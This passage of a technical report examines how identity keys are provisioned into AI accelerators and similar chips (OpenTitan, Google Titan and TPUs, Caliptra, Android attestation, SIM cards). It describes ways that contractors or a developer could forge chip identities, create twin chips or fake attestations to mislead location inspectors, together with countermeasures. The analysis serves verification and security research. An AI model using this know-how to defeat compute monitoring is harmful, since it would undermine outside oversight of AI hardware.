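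4. The test machine has the appliance check the tag, and stops the process if the tag is wrong.
5. The appliance generates the chip's permanent secrets and its endorsement certificate, encrypts both for the temporary key and gives them to the test machine to pass on.
6. The chip checks that the sender is on a list of approved appliances, decrypts the package and stores the secrets.
7. The test machine installs the factory software. The chip derives its identity key and checks that it matches the certificate.

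The encryption in step 5 has to keep the secrets from the test machine, which sees every message. It uses the same curve arithmetic as the identity key itself. The chip has a temporary private key *c* and sends out *C = c·G*. The appliance has a permanent pair, *a* and *A = a·G*, and makes a fresh pair for this message, *e* and *E = e·G*. It then computes *e·C* and *a·C*, while the chip computes *c·E* and *c·A*. The results agree, because

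*e·C = e·c·G = c·E* and *a·C = a·c·G = c·A*.

Both sides turn these two shared values into an encryption key. The test machine can read *C*, *A* and *E*, but it can't compute the shared values without either *c* or both *a* and *e*. Because *e* is new each time, so is the encryption key. The permanent key *a* lets the chip verify that a genuine appliance sent the message.

The appliance must also verify that the public key *C* came from the chip. Otherwise the test machine could make its own temporary key pair, send that public key in place of *C*, and decrypt the secrets it receives. The tag in step 3 is meant to prevent this. It is a message authentication code, *t = MAC(k, m)*, computed from the message *m* and a secret *k* that only the chip and the appliance should have. If the test machine changes *m*, it can't compute a matching tag without *k*.

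On-chip generation starts with the same two steps and then needs fewer secrets in transit:

1. The chip generates its permanent secrets with its own random number generator, stores them and locks the fuses.
2. It derives its identity key pair and sends out the public key and serial number with a tag made from *k*.
3. The appliance checks the tag, signs an endorsement certificate and returns it with a tag of its own.
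4. The chip checks that tag and stores the certificate. The test machine installs the factory software, and the chip makes the same final check as in injection.

In both versions the appliance finally sends the certificate to the register.

Someone who took over the appliance could certify keys that belong to no chip, and could also copy every chip's secrets if the appliance injects them. This is a serious risk for a machine in a contractor's building, so the appliance needs an HSM and runs only signed software.

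### If the contractors work together

The specification treats the foundry and the OSAT as untrusted with device secrets and the appliance's signing keys. It also assumes that the two do not collude to attack the authentication method, by which the chip and the appliance come to share *k*. It mentions that the project considered "some mitigations" for collusion, but the public text omits the details of the authentication method.

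OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes a working version from 2025. At wafer test, the appliance creates a 256-bit Wafer Authentication Secret, which the test machine passes to the chip. At final test, the chip uses a key derived from that secret to authenticate its certificate request.

The firm that runs final test never handles the secret, so it can't invent a valid request by itself. The firm that runs wafer test could record the secret as it passes through, but it has no part in the later step where the appliance issues certificates. Together they could do the following for chip number 5,000:

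1. The wafer-test firm records the chip's secret and gives it to the final-test firm.
2. The final-test firm makes a key pair on an ordinary computer and submits the public key under the chip's serial number, authenticated with the stolen secret.
3. The appliance finds the request valid and signs an endorsement certificate.
4. The two firms report the real chip as defective.

The contractors now have a false identity with a genuine certificate. If keys were injected instead of generated on the chip, the same trick would make the appliance send them the secrets intended for chip 5,000. It would not give them the keys of chips that had generated their own normally. The developer could still notice an extra certificate when it compared certificates with chips delivered. To prevent that, the contractors would have to get the certificate cancelled as belonging to a scrapped chip, which would also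 make it useless, or deliver a faulty chip in place of the missing one.

The assumption that contractors do not collude offers no protection if one company runs both tests, because that company could act alone. This could realistically happen with AI chips, since TSMC is also among the firms that package and test chips for Broadcom. A developer in that position could put its own sealed equipment at wafer test as well, or give the two tests to different firms.

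Even a foundry acting alone could alter the circuit, for example by weakening the random number generator. Anyone can check OpenTitan's public design for mistakes, but this can't show that the foundry built the chip as designed.

### What is public about identity in TPUs

Titan is part of Titanium, a wider set of Google security hardware. Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware starting with the sixth TPU generation, Trillium, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). It did so for Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on personal data from users' devices and aims to keep that data from everyone else, including Google. At launch, the service discarded a user's data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced a persistent memory, so the service now has to protect some personal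 data for longer.

A user's phone connects to a front-end server, which passes the request through other servers to the TPUs. Before a server takes part, it must produce an attestation of its hardware and software, which Google's systems compare with "internal reference values". Google describes the keys behind these attestations as "factory-provisioned keys bound to Titan". The phrase suggests that TPU servers depend on the Titan process, or one like it, but does not identify the factory, the party that installs the keys or the CA.

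Google does not appear to have said publicly who provisions identity keys for TPUs. Its descriptions of Titan, Titanium and Private AI Compute do not specify this. Given how Google handles Titan, it most likely provisions the TPU keys itself, but this is an inference.

It is also unclear whether the key is in the TPU itself. Titan is a separate chip that Google can mount next to an AI accelerator. But Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, from September 2024, also lists TPUs among the chips served by Caliptra, a security block that is built into a larger chip and provides its own unique identity. According to the same document, an attacker can tamper with the relatively slow connection between a separate security chip and the processor it protects, which is much harder when both are on one piece of silicon. In a location check, a key in a separate Titan would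 show only where the Titan is, so an inspector would need further proof that a particular TPU was still attached to it.

Outside customers may soon press Google for answers. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) announced the TPU 8tx, Google's confidential-computing TPU. Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026) reports that the chip is due in 2027 and will encrypt sensitive data at the chip level.

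### Protection from insiders, but not from Google

Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reported in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) that the system protects users well against malicious insiders, but that user data could still leak if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Their example is Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's servers. It checks each server's attestation and then issues a signed token that other servers accept. Google could make it issue a fraudulent token to a server that copies user data.

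Anderson and colleagues considered this power unavoidable. Some machine has to process the data, and whoever designs and builds that machine can add a way to get the data out. Cryptographic methods that hide the data from the machine can handle small tasks such as producing a signature, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation.

That argument is convincing for private data but applies only partly to identity keys. Signing a certificate takes very little computation, and someone other than Google could technically do it or keep the register. An outside CA would prevent Google from certifying a key that was never in a chip. Google could still design the chip to leak its key, but that is harder.

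Google could currently use that method without breaking any of Titan's safeguards. It could assemble its quorum, register a new Scribe in its own laboratory and connect the Scribe to a computer that imitates a new chip. Because Google has the class key, the manifest and the resulting certificate would look like any others. Google could also leave real chips out of the register. Google Cloud's threat model for Titanium covers outside attackers and rogue employees and contractors, but not the company itself, which is reasonable for a system built to protect Google's own infrastructure.

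The quorum gives outsiders some assurance, because several employees would have to take part in the fraud and any of them could refuse or report it. But Google chooses the members, and outsiders cannot confirm that a ceremony took place as described.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows a chip to sign its own certificate, which others check against the register instead of checking a CA's signature. The document describes trusting the register as "no different than having to trust" the Silicon Creator's CA. Publishing the register would let outsiders see which chips Google had listed and notice later changes, but they still could not tell whether each entry stood for a real chip. OpenTitan's identity certificates also have no expiration date, so a false one would remain valid until the Silicon Creator revoked it.

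Google publishes digital fingerprints of the programs that Private AI Compute runs, and it plans to let outside experts inspect attestations to confirm that servers run only those programs. If TPU servers follow the Titan model, the attestations would still depend on keys that Google had certified. Apple has gone further for the Google Cloud servers it uses, which have Nvidia processors and Titan chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps its own ledger of that hardware and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from at least two independent vendors.

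## Caliptra: a shared design for chip identity with three ways to assign its certificates

Caliptra is an open design for a small security block that companies can build into their own processors. It gives each processor an identity key and signs attestations of the firmware the processor runs. Engineers call such a block a root of trust because all later checks depend on it. Unlike Titan, which is a separate chip, Caliptra is on the same silicon as the processor it identifies and takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter.

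AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, publishes the circuits and firmware for anyone to use. The four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so three of them can overrule the fourth (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

Companies that adopt Caliptra share a design, but each decides who installs the secrets and who signs the certificates. Version 2.0 of the specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) does not cover the work done at packaging and test contractors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* does, but following it is optional even for chips that carry the Caliptra trademark. An inspector who knows that a chip contains Caliptra therefore knows how it derives its keys, but not who could have forged a key.

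### Which AI chips contain it

The specification describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that the companies have committed to building it into a planned generation of products. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that the first chips with Caliptra would reach the market in 2026.

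Google has come closest to confirming that an AI chip uses Caliptra. Google Cloud lists TPUs among the processors that Caliptra serves, but doesn't specify a generation. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a presentation on the seventh generation, lists an "integrated root-of-trust" that supports secure start-up, testing and debugging. That fits Caliptra, but the slides don't name it.

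The evidence for Microsoft and AMD is weaker. Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025) presented Caliptra as part of the security of Microsoft's cloud but did not name an AI accelerator that contains it. Bryankel reports "broad adoption", also without naming a chip. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, AMD's Venice server processor has an enhanced root of trust and an attestable manufacturing history, but those features do not establish that AMD used Caliptra, and Venice is not an AI accelerator. Axiado names Caliptra as part of one of its products, but that product is a server control chip.

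None of the three large companies appears to have publicly identified an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. Recent TPUs are the most likely candidates.

### One seed, four generations of keys

Each chip's fuses hold a scrambled 512-bit seed. When the chip powers on, Caliptra unscrambles the seed with an obfuscation key that is built into the circuits and is the same in every chip of that design. The result is the unique device secret (UDS), from which the chip derives all its other keys.

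CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification of the block's permanent start-up program, gives the derivation step by step. It uses a one-way function *H(k, x)*, which mixes a secret *k* with some data *x*. Someone who sees the result and *x* still cannot work out *k*. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chip computes four secrets in turn:

*I = H(UDS, label)*

*L = H(I, F)*

*M = H(L, m)*

*R = H(M, r)*

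*F* is a number that the chip's owner can add after delivery. The value *m* stands for a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the first firmware to run, together with the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is on. The value *r* is a hash of the main firmware, which runs next. Each of the four secrets produces its own keys:

| Secret | Key | What signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | IDevID, the chip's permanent identity key | The certificate authority (CA) |
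| *L* | LDevID, an identity key the owner can refresh | The IDevID key |
| *M* | Key of the first firmware | The LDevID key |
| *R* | Key of the main firmware | The key of the first firmware |

At each level, the chip makes one elliptic-curve key pair and one for ML-DSA, a newer method meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The chip erases the UDS and the private IDevID key from its working memory once it has signed the LDevID certificate, and derives them again the next time it powers on. When an inspector challenges the chip, it therefore signs with a firmware key, and she follows the certificates from that key up to the CA. If someone loads different firmware, the firmware hash changes, and so do the keys and certificates. She can compare the hash in the certificate with the hashes of firmware versions she has reviewed.

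This protection fails if someone has copied the UDS and knows *F*. They can then run the same four steps on an ordinary computer, using the hash of any firmware version on the inspector's list. This would produce a valid attestation that a genuine chip was running reviewed firmware, although there was no chip and the firmware was not running.

### The chip's own random number, or one from outside

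Version 2.x can generate the seed on the chip. The contractor's test machine sets a request bit and restarts the chip. Caliptra confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, draws a 512-bit seed from its own random number generator, writes it to the fuses and locks them. The test machine receives signals for "in progress" and then "success" or "failure", but does not receive the seed.

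Caliptra also tests its random number generator. By default, one test fails if any of the generator's wires gives the same bit 41 times in a row, which a working wire would do by chance about once in a trillion tries. This catches a broken generator, but not one that someone has deliberately weakened.

Alternatively, the seed can be injected. A hardware security module (HSM) or another source outside Caliptra generates the 512-bit seed, and factory equipment writes it to the fuses. In version 1.0 the seed always came from outside the Caliptra block, though it could come from another part of the same chip.

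With injection, the HSM's operator could keep a copy of the scrambled seed, and the test machine could record it on the way to the chip. Anyone with the seed would still need the obfuscation key to turn it into the UDS. That key, like Titan's class key, is part of the circuit layout that the foundry receives, so a company that fabricates and tests the chips might be able to get both the key and the seed. A developer that designed the chip and ran the HSM could have both from the start.

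### From raw silicon to a certified chip

A new chip starts in the raw state, in which it can do almost nothing. A circuit based on OpenTitan's lifecycle controller then moves it forward through a series of states and records each move in fuses, so the chip cannot go back. In the provisioning guide, CHIPS Alliance describes the sequence as the test machine performs it:

1. The test machine sends an unlock token, and the chip enters a test state.
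2. The test machine checks the circuits and burns in the tokens that control later changes of state.
3. It moves the chip to the manufacturing state.
4. It burns in hashes of the public keys that will check the chip's firmware. It then asks Caliptra to generate a seed, or writes one from outside.
5. It asks for a certificate signing request. Caliptra puts its public IDevID key into the request, signs it with the matching private key and adds an authentication tag.
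6. The test machine forwards the request and the tag to an HSM, which checks the tag and signs an endorsement certificate.
7. The test machine can store the certificate in the product's memory. It then moves the chip to the production state.

The state determines which parts of the chip the test machine can reach:

| State | Through the debugging port | For testing circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Lifecycle controller only | None |
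| Test, unlocked | All parts, including Caliptra's core | Whole chip |
| Manufacturing | Lifecycle controller, plus a chip-level port if the designer allows it | None |
| Production | Lifecycle controller only | None |

The chip is most exposed in the unlocked test state, when it has no identity secret yet. The direct route into Caliptra's core is closed by the time the chip makes its seed. A secret token can reopen that route in the manufacturing state, but Caliptra then has to clear its secrets. If the chip generated its own seed, the test machine has access to the public key, the tag and the certificate, but has no identity secret to copy.

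### Swapped requests and twin chips

The chip's signature on its certificate request proves that whoever made the request holds the matching private key, but not that the request came from a chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not stop someone between the chip and the HSM from swapping in a request for their own key, which could get a false identity certified.

Version 2.0 added the authentication tag, *t = MAC(k, request)*, and CHIPS Alliance lists the secret *k* among the new hardware features. As in OpenTitan, a test machine that does not have *k* cannot substitute its own request. But *k* is the chip vendor's secret, so the vendor can compute a valid tag for any request. The check therefore protects the vendor from its contractors but does not help outsiders who distrust the vendor.

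CHIPS Alliance also tells vendors to consider whether the equipment that injects seeds could write the same seed into several chips. Two chips of the same design with the same seed have the same IDevID. One could answer location checks in Finland while the other ran 6,000 km away. The tag in version 2.0 would not help, since both are real chips and hold *k*.

Twin chips would be harder to expose than a copied key on a laptop. An inspector who visited the Finnish data center would find a genuine chip that signed her challenge correctly. To discover the fraud, she would have to find the other twin or notice that the factory had shipped more working chips than it had certified keys. Generating the key on the chip prevents twins as long as the random number generator works.

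CHIPS Alliance argues that vendors have an incentive to prevent these attacks, because repairs and confidential computing depend on the same certificates. That is plausible for a company whose customers could sue it or buy elsewhere, but a developer that wanted to misreport the location of its own chips would have the opposite incentive. A false IDevID certificate would also not expire until the end of the year 9999. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run an online service that reports which certificates they have revoked, but for an in-house chip, the developer would run that service itself.

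### Three ways to divide the work

In 2025 engineers from Google and Microsoft presented three scenarios for provisioning Caliptra. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, distinguish between a chip's vendor, which supplies it, and its owner, which uses it:

| | Vendor and owner are the same | Vendor builds for an owner | Vendor builds for the open market |
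|---|---|---|---|
| Whose test equipment sets the seed | Owner's | Vendor's | Vendor's |
| Who collects the certificate request | Owner | Vendor, which sends it to the owner | Vendor |
| Who signs the certificate | Owner, either at once or later from a secure database | Owner, when it takes in the chip | Vendor |
| State of the chip on delivery | Depends on the owner, which runs the whole process | Has a seed but no certificate | Fully provisioned, apart from the owner's number *F* |

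A developer's in-house chip belongs in the first column. The test equipment may be in a contractor's building, but the developer manages it, collects the requests and signs the certificates. This is developer-held provisioning, and no one else has a role in this scenario. If the developer signs later from a database, the database needs as much protection as the HSM, because anyone who could add an entry could get a false identity certified.

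A TPU could also come close to the second column if Broadcom or another partner tested the chips for Google and collected the requests. That would help outsiders slightly, because the partner would have its own record of which keys came from real chips, and an auditor could compare that record with Google's certificates. But Google would still sign the certificates, and the partner would have little reason to upset a large customer.

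Different companies certify and run a chip only when the vendor sells it to others. This could be true of the TPUs that Google sells, with Google certifying the chip and the customer running it. The same chip design could therefore deserve more trust in a customer's data center than in one of Google's.

### Thirty-two bytes from the owner

A company that buys a finished chip cannot rule out that the vendor or a contractor kept a copy of its secrets. Caliptra's answer is field entropy, the number *F* in the derivation. It consists of 32 bytes of fuses in four slots of 8 bytes each, which the owner can fill after delivery. (Another passage in the specification describes two slots of 16 bytes, which gives the same total.)

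Suppose that someone copied a chip's UDS at the factory. When the chip arrives, the owner protects it as follows:

1. The owner has the chip burn a random number into the slots.
2. The chip restarts and derives a new LDevID from *L = H(I, F)*.
3. The owner records the new public key in its own list.
4. From then on, the owner accepts only that LDevID for the chip, even if the IDevID key signs a certificate for another one.

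The thief can still compute *I* but not *L*, because *L* depends on *F*. The thief can therefore no longer use the stolen secret to impersonate the chip to this owner.

The protection depends on how many slots the owner fills. One slot holds 64 bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A thief who has the UDS and has seen the new public key can test guesses without contacting the chip. A very large computing cluster making a trillion guesses per second would find *F* within about seven months. Filling all four slots gives 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to guess, but an owner that fills them all at once cannot refresh the key again later.

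The first registration is vulnerable because a thief with the UDS can sign a certificate for a forged LDevID. The IDevID's signature therefore cannot be the owner's only evidence that the new key is in the chip. CHIPS Alliance expects owners to register chips in a way that a remote attacker cannot interfere with. Field entropy also does not help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when the chip goes back for repair.

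### Could an outside authority fill the slots?

CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy for owners and does not discuss its use by anyone else. But the way LDevID keys are derived suggests that an outside authority could fill the field entropy slots in a developer's chips and keep the list of LDevID keys. It could also sign certificates for those keys, since the specification allows an owner's CA to certify an LDevID. The chip's identity would then combine a secret from the developer's factory with one from the authority.

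This could work against a developer that had kept copies of its chips' secrets, but only if the authority met several conditions:

- **A real chip.** A computer with a copied UDS could pretend to be a chip, accept the authority's number and derive the correct LDevID. The authority would have to handle each chip itself, or watch closely while someone else did.
- **A secret number.** The developer's firmware runs on the chip and might be able to record *F* as it goes into the fuses. The authority would need to review that firmware or load its own.
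- **Full slots.** If any slot were empty, the developer could fill it and change the LDevID. Caliptra also has a command that erases field entropy, which the developer might be able to use. Neither would let it forge the registered key, but it could make a chip drop off the authority's list and blame a fault.

An authority that met these conditions would not need to control the factory's HSM. It could work at a warehouse or data center after the contractors had finished. But it would have to reach every chip before the developer used it, which would be a large job because fleets have hundreds of thousands of chips. It also could not register chips that the developer hid from it.

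A newer specification may make certification by outsiders easier. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a standard way for data center operators and their customers to install their own identity certificates, in its announcement of an October 2026 conference talk by Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD. The chip makes a new key pair and produces a certificate request tied to its existing identity and current firmware. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to adopt the method.

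An authority could presumably use the same procedure to issue its own certificates and keep its own register, without designing special equipment for each chip. But the new certificate would depend on the old identity. If the developer had certified a false identity at the factory, a computer that held that identity's keys could produce a convincing request for a new certificate.

### Both firmware signatures from one company

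The vendor and the owner must both sign Caliptra's own firmware. Each signs twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a quantum-resistant one, so a full firmware package carries four signatures. The chip checks the vendor's public keys against hashes in its fuses. It can do the same for the owner's keys, in which case it refuses to start firmware that the owner has not signed.

This arrangement protects a buyer from its supplier, because a vendor would also need the buyer's signature to install malicious firmware. The hash of the buyer's public key goes into the first firmware's key and certificate, so a remote inspector can see whose approval the chip requires.

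When the vendor and owner are the same company, that company provides all four signatures. It could sign firmware that leaks the chip's attestation keys or reports less computing than the chip has done. This would change the firmware's hash, but an inspector would notice only if she had a list of acceptable hashes and some way to know what each version did. Public source code helps with Caliptra's own firmware, but she would also need access to the firmware that counts a TPU's operations, which would be Google's.

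An outside authority could in principle sign firmware in the owner's place. If the factory burned in the hash of the authority's key instead of the developer's, Caliptra would start only firmware that the authority had approved. This too is an inference from the design, and CHIPS Alliance does not propose it. A developer would have good reason to object, because it would need the authority's signature before installing an urgent security fix across its fleet.

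## Android phones and SIM cards: private keys handled by contractors

A company that uses Caliptra can inject a secret into each chip or let the chip generate its own. Android phones and SIM cards show how injection works at very large scale. Google used to send secret keys to phone makers, whose factories installed them. It has since moved to on-chip generation, partly to stop keys from leaking. SIM card makers still install secrets and send copies to the network operators, which need them.

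### Google's keys in phone makers' factories

Before a carmaker puts a digital key on someone's phone, it may want proof that the phone is genuine and runs unmodified software. Android phones provide this proof through attestation. Protected hardware signs a statement about the phone's software and a key the hardware holds, and a chain of certificates links the signature to Google's root. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* dates the feature to Android 7.0, released in 2016.

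Attestation became compulsory with Android 8.0 a year later. Barnes and Willden (2019) explained in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that phone makers had to install "a batch attestation key provided by Google" on each phone during manufacture. Google controlled the certificates, but it sent the private keys to the makers, whose production lines wrote them into the phones. The makers were producing their own phones and were not Google's contractors, but they had the same opportunity to copy keys as a test contractor that injects them into AI chips.

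Batches of phones shared each key because a key unique to one phone would let apps and websites track its owner. The compatibility rules for Android 8, in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, required this sharing and suggested one key per 100,000 units of a model. The keys therefore had to be injected, because a phone that draws its own random number ends up with a key that no other phone has.

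A batch key also shows only that the signer is one of 100,000 phones, while an identity key shows which one. If AI chips used batch keys, their location reports would be useless, because one chip in Finland could sign reports for all the others in its batch.

### One leaked key affects a whole batch

Anyone with a copy of a batch key can pass off a computer or modified phone as a genuine phone, as often as they like. A service can't recognize the impostors by their key because the genuine phones in the batch share it. Google learns of leaked keys from social media and other public sites, analysis of attestations in use, and researchers' reports, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*.

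Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which services are supposed to check. But revocation also hurts the phones' owners. Suppose a maker has sold 5 million phones of one model that share 50 keys. Revoking one key stops every impostor that uses it, but also makes 100,000 customers' phones fail the check. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days, but it considers how many people this would affect and usually waits if the phones can securely receive a new key.

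Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure, mishandling and extraction by an attacker as reasons for revoking keys, but do not say which is most common, so the leaks do not prove that factories in particular were careless. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) does say that the old method created a risk of keys being mismanaged during manufacturing.

Unique keys would reduce the harm from a single leaked key, since revoking it would affect only one AI chip. But they would not make the factory safer, because the injection equipment would still handle every key.

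### Only the public key leaves the phone

The replacement is called Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), which Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, announced in March 2022. It works as follows:

1. The phone's protected hardware derives a permanent key pair from a unique device secret (UDS). The factory reads out the public key, and the phone maker usually uploads it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the hardware generates a pool of further key pairs for attestation.
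3. The hardware puts the new public keys into a certificate request and signs it with the permanent private key.
4. Google's server checks that signature against the public key from the factory and returns the certificates.
5. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app. It requests more certificates when the old ones expire or the pool runs low.

The permanent key is unique to one phone, like an AI chip's identity key, but apps have no access to it. Google also splits the work between servers, so the server that recognizes the phone has no access to the new attestation keys. Batch keys are no longer necessary for privacy, and the factory has no private key to leak.

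The certificates lasted up to two months in 2022 and now last 14 days. If Google learns that a phone's software has a security flaw, it can stop issuing certificates to that phone and resume after an update. It can also revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. Each certificate can include the approximate number of certificates the phone has received in the past 30 days, so a key copied to many devices would probably show an unusually high count.

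Short-lived certificates could also help with AI chips. If a certificate authority (CA) refused to renew a stolen chip's certificate, the chip would have no valid certificate after two weeks, whereas a Caliptra identity certificate practically never expires. But this works only if the CA is willing to refuse. A developer that ran its own CA could renew a false identity every two weeks, and the number of certificates would look normal if one computer was imitating one chip.

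In RKP, the phone's protected hardware has no built-in server address or certificate for Google. Ordinary Android software determines where the certificate request goes, so a different CA could certify the same phone without new hardware. If AI chips worked the same way, a developer could switch to an outside CA after building them, provided the new CA had a trustworthy list of the chips' public keys.

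### Two systems in use in 2026

The changeover has taken years because Google introduced RKP in stages and cannot convert every old phone.

| Android version | Year | Policy on attestation keys |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 2016 | Attestation introduced |
| 8.0 | 2017 | Makers must install Google's batch keys |
| 12 | 2021 | RKP introduced as an option |
| 13 | 2022 | RKP compulsory, according to the March 2022 announcement |
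| 15 | 2024 | RKP compulsory according to the platform documentation, but optional according to the app developers' documentation |
| 16 | 2025 | New models support only RKP |

Google also replaced the root key with an elliptic-curve key, which began signing certificates on February 1, 2026. Since April 10, phones that use RKP have received certificates only under the new root, as Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms. Google plans to add a quantum-resistant key later.

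Older phones with factory-installed keys cannot switch, so they remain under the old root, which uses RSA, an older signature method. That root's current certificate expires in March 2042. A service can now tell from the root whether a phone relies on a factory-installed key, and could decide to trust that phone less. But rejecting all such phones would turn away their owners, so the old keys will matter for as long as people keep the phones. A developer that injected keys into its AI chips and later regretted it could face the same problem with the chips already in its data centers.

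### Why a SIM card's secret has to travel

A SIM card proves its identity with a secret number *K* that the network operator also knows. When a phone connects, the network sends the card a random number *r*. The card computes

*a = f(K, r)* and *e = g(K, r)*,

where *f* and *g* are one-way functions. It returns *a*, which the operator compares with its own result. Neither side transmits *e*, which they use to encrypt calls and data between the phone and the network. An eavesdropper who sees *r* and *a* can't work out *K*, but the operator can check the answer only if it has *K* too.

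The card maker installs *K* during personalization, the step that turns identical blank cards into individual ones. It then sends the operator a file with the secrets of all the cards in the order. GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2024), a standard from the mobile operators' trade association, lists these files among the assets that a site must keep confidential. (UICC is the technical name for a SIM card.) A typical *K* is 128 bits long, so the secrets of a million cards take up only 16 megabytes. Anyone who intercepts such a file can imitate the cards without physical access to them.

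### The theft reported at Gemalto

*The Great SIM Heist* (Scahill and Begley, February 19, 2015) reported that a joint unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into the network of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen encryption keys, according to secret documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The agencies had also searched the email and Facebook accounts of employees at card makers and telecom companies to find a way to get the keys, according to Statewatch's *The Great SIM Heist*, which quotes the article. A passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, adds that stolen keys could unlock communications the agencies had recorded earlier.

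Gemalto (2015) published its own findings six days later. It acknowledged that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened" and described two sophisticated attacks from 2010. In June, someone tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, someone sent an operator fake Gemalto emails containing malicious software. The company also found several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

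Gemalto disputed the scale of the theft, saying that the intruders had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, and that a massive theft was therefore impossible. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including a Somali one that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges listed in one document, or 2%, came from card makers. Gemalto also said it normally sent keys through a secure transfer system, and that the documents recorded a failed attempt to get keys for Pakistani networks, with which it used that system.

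These details make it plausible that many of the stolen keys came from other companies. However, Gemalto had a strong interest in reassuring its customers, and it was investigating events from more than four years earlier. It detected no intrusion into its secure networks, but it could have missed one, especially one by two of the world's most capable spy agencies.

The company's claim that the attack could not affect 3G and 4G cards also seems too broad. These networks have better encryption, and the card and network authenticate each other, but they still derive their encryption keys from a secret shared by the card and the operator. Someone who obtained that secret and any operator-specific values stored with it could compute the same keys.

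According to both accounts, the agencies aimed to intercept keys in transit between card makers and operators. A secure factory does little to protect keys that are exposed after they leave it.

### How the GSMA audits card makers

The GSMA runs a voluntary accreditation scheme for sites that personalize SIM cards, though an operator can require accreditation in a contract. Under the scheme's audit rules, *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), each audit team consists of two people from different companies, both selected by the GSMA. They usually spend several days at the site, where they read documents, interview staff and run tests. The site processes one test file of card data before the visit and another while the auditors watch.

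Auditors also check that the site tracks faulty cards until it destroys them. The standard defines a "duplicate" as two or more items that carry the same information when each should have its own. In AI chips, the equivalents would be scrapped chips with working keys and chips that share a secret. According to Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry*, accredited sites must also have a process for notifying other companies that may have been affected by a security incident.

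A site applies for its audit months ahead and agrees on the dates, so it has time to prepare. Under GSMA's *SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023), auditors therefore look for evidence that security measures are part of normal operations and have worked over time. The site pays the GSMA for the audit instead of paying the auditors directly, which gives them some distance from the company they are judging.

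The GSMA still runs its accreditation schemes. A site near Madrid holds a certificate valid until June 2028 under a related scheme for managing subscriptions remotely (GSMA, *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) Subscription Management (SM)*, 2026).

A similar audit could make it harder for a contractor to steal an AI chip's key. It would have to start earlier in production than the GSMA's, which covers personalization but not the manufacture and testing of the blank chips, because AI chips often receive their keys during final test. Its purpose would also have to change from protecting the customer to protecting outsiders from the customer. GSMA audits protect the operators who buy the cards, but when a developer has its own chips made, the developer is the customer.

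The GSMA has more power over eSIMs, SIM chips that can download a new operator's details. These also have signature keys and certificates. An issuer approved by the GSMA certifies a card maker's key, and the maker uses that key to certify individual chips. In a reply published by Security Explorations, a security research firm, the GSMA said that a maker needs site accreditation to get this certificate. An outside body thus decides which makers may certify chips, but a maker could still certify a chip that does not exist.

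### Signatures need no second copy

Unlike a SIM card, an AI chip that signs its messages doesn't need to share a secret. If the chip generates its own private key, no one else needs a copy.

With a shared secret, every party checking a chip would need its own copy. If three governments monitored the same chip, the secret would be in at least four places, and any of the three could forge the chip's reports. A report would then be weak evidence in a dispute, because the developer could accuse a government of forging it. With signatures, any number of governments can check reports using the same public key, and none of them can forge one.

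However, using signatures does not prove that a private key was never outside the chip. Android's batch keys were signature keys, and Google still sent them to factories. Under the GSMA's production standard, an eSIM's key pair is generated before personalization, which suggests that some makers generate it outside the chip and then inject it. An inspector therefore has to ask both what kind of key it is and how it got into the chip.

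### Who confirms that the key came from a phone

Generating the key pair on the chip keeps the private key away from the factory, but Google still needs to know that each public key came from a real phone and not from another device, such as a laptop at the factory. Authentication on the test floor, as in OpenTitan, can stop a rogue employee from submitting a false key, but it can't stop a company that controls the authentication secrets from doing so.

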